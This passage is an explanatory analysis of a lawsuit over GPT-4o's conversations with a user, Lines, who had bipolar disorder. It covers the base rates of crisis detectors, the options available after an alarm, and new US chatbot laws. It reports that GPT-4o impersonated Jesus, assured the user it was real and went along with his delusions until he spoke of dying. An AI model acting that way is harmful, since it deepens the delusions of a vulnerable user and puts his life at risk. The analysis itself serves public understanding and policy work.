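In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, not the 800,000 in the complaint. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each group would be about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

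These estimates are uncertain because such conversations are so rare that a small change in method can substantially alter the result. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are in a manic or psychotic crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that 5% of users who have disclosed a diagnosis are in crisis in a given week. All three figures are invented for illustration.

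| | All weekly users | 100,000 users who disclosed a diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In crisis | 560,000 (0.07%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Correctly flagged | 504,000 | 4,500 |
| Missed | 56,000 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 8 million | 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 6% | About 83% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are more reliable in the second because more of the people screened there are ill. This is the best argument for using a disclosed diagnosis, and it supports the lawyers' claim that GPT-4o should have flagged Lines.

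The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% are in crisis, which may be too high because most people with bipolar disorder are well most of the time. If 2% were in crisis, about 65% of the flags would be right, which is still far better than 6%.

The improvement burdens people who were open about their illness. If OpenAI screened them every week and the errors were independent, a person who stayed well all year would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so some people would never trigger the detector, while others, such as devout believers with bipolar disorder, would trigger it repeatedly. Someone with the same beliefs who had never mentioned a diagnosis would not face this scrutiny.

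OpenAI could reduce the unfairness by letting people choose closer monitoring when they disclose a diagnosis. It could also watch for changes in a user's behaviour, which doesn't require a diagnosis. In a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests such a safeguard needn't make ChatGPT worse for everyone else. But OpenAI says this work currently focuses on self-harm and harm to others, so it might not detect a delusion like Lines's before the user talks about dying.

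### What should happen after an alarm?

A detector that is right 6% of the time can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. Sending the police to eight million homes would be reckless, but ChatGPT could ask eight million people how they have been sleeping without imposing much on them.

The mildest response is for ChatGPT to stop playing a role. When Lines asked to speak to God in October 2025, the model declined to impersonate a divine being but offered to stay with him "spiritually and emotionally". A chatbot can therefore give up a role and still offer the user support. In tests that replayed real delusional conversations, a newer model could also stop agreeing partway through, though the tests measured its replies, not the effect on anyone's health. A user who believes in the role could still find the change painful, and might think that Jesus had rejected him or was testing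 his faith.

In OpenAI's published example of the reply it wants in such cases, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and offers breathing and grounding exercises. It then suggests contacting a doctor, friend or relative, gives a crisis number, and invites him to keep talking. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project. Some clinicians might find the denial too blunt, since they are often taught not to endorse a delusion or argue with it.

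Referring someone to a crisis line is easy and does little harm if they turn out not to be at risk. Research has generally found that asking people about suicide doesn't put the idea into their heads. But a phone number is easy to ignore, and the lawyers reasonably argue that it can give a false impression of safety if the chatbot then carries on as before. GPT-4o would also have needed to stop playing Jesus first, because a hotline number from Jesus would have made little sense to a man who thought Jesus was about to collect him.

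Ending the conversation, as the lawyers prefer, could leave a user like Lines feeling abandoned. On 22 March, when Jesus had failed to appear, he wrote, "You said you'd be here. And you're not." Suicide prevention experts say human connection is critical, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). That view supports keeping the user talking to ChatGPT only until a person can take over.

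Human review could provide that person, but not for every flag. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 8.5 million weekly flags in the example, OpenAI would need roughly 17,700 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the flags of users who had disclosed a diagnosis would take about 11 reviewers per 100,000 such users. Strangers would read private messages in both cases, mostly from people who were well in the first and mostly from people who were ill in the second. Review would also have to be fast. Lines asked for help on 28 March and wrote an hour later that he surrendered, so a review the next morning would have been too late. The lawyers cite OpenAI's August 2025 post as proof that it already had trained reviewers, but the post described their role in cases where users were planning to hurt other people.

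OpenAI can also alert someone the user trusts through Trusted Contact, an optional feature it introduced in May 2026. NPR reported that a person already in crisis may find it hard to set up. The feature might have suited Lines, who had at least one person worried enough to ask for a wellness check. It would suit others less well, such as someone whose only contact is an abusive partner. A false alarm would also reveal private thoughts to someone the user has to face the next day.

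| Response | Harm from a false alarm | Main risk in a real crisis | Best opportunity in Lines's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the role | Small: interrupts fiction or prayer | He feels rejected | 21 March, when GPT-4o first replied as Jesus |
| Refer to a crisis line | Small | He ignores or distrusts it | 22 March, when he asked to die |
| End the chat | Moderate | It leaves him alone | Only after another person had taken over |
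| Human review | Moderate: a stranger reads private messages | It comes too late | 17 to 22 March |
| Alert a contact | Large | The contact is unsuitable or doesn't respond | 22 March, if he had named someone |

OpenAI can combine these responses. A sensible system would start with those that do the least harm when they are mistaken, and would involve other people as the evidence of danger grew. In Lines's case, the first step didn't require detecting that a user was at risk, because a chatbot has no good reason to assure anyone that it really is Jesus.

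### What the new chatbot laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, settles some of these questions for future users by regulating "companion chatbots". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*), nine months too late for Lines to sue under it.

The law requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This applies to adults as well as children. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they have made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

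SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI could dispute it. The law's definition includes any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT for much else. *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025) lists OpenAI among the affected companies, though it is a news report and not a legal authority. Lines's lawyers describe GPT-4o as an always-available confidant that remembered him, which closely matches the definition.

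SB 243 would have done little for Lines before 22 March even if it had been in force. It doesn't mention mania or delusions, so it would not have required a different answer on 1 March. It requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Lines's belief that he was talking to a divine being would not have triggered that requirement, because a reasonable person would not have shared it. The law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, but only for users known to be minors.

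Other states have gone further in some respects. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires crisis referrals and regular disclosures that users are talking to an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, says these also cover chatbot design and features that maximise engagement, which is much closer to Lines's complaint about GPT-4o. Washington's definition is so broad that it could include chatbots whose makers don't consider them companions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

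Legislators, however, have mostly focused on children. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bills' stated aim is to protect children, so a 34-year-old in Lines's position may gain little from them.

Adults who are harmed will therefore still depend mostly on claims like the ones Lines is bringing. SB 243 leaves those claims intact because its duties add to those in other laws. OpenAI could refer every suicidal user to a crisis line, as the statute requires, and still be liable for failing to warn people with bipolar disorder that its chatbot might agree with their delusions.
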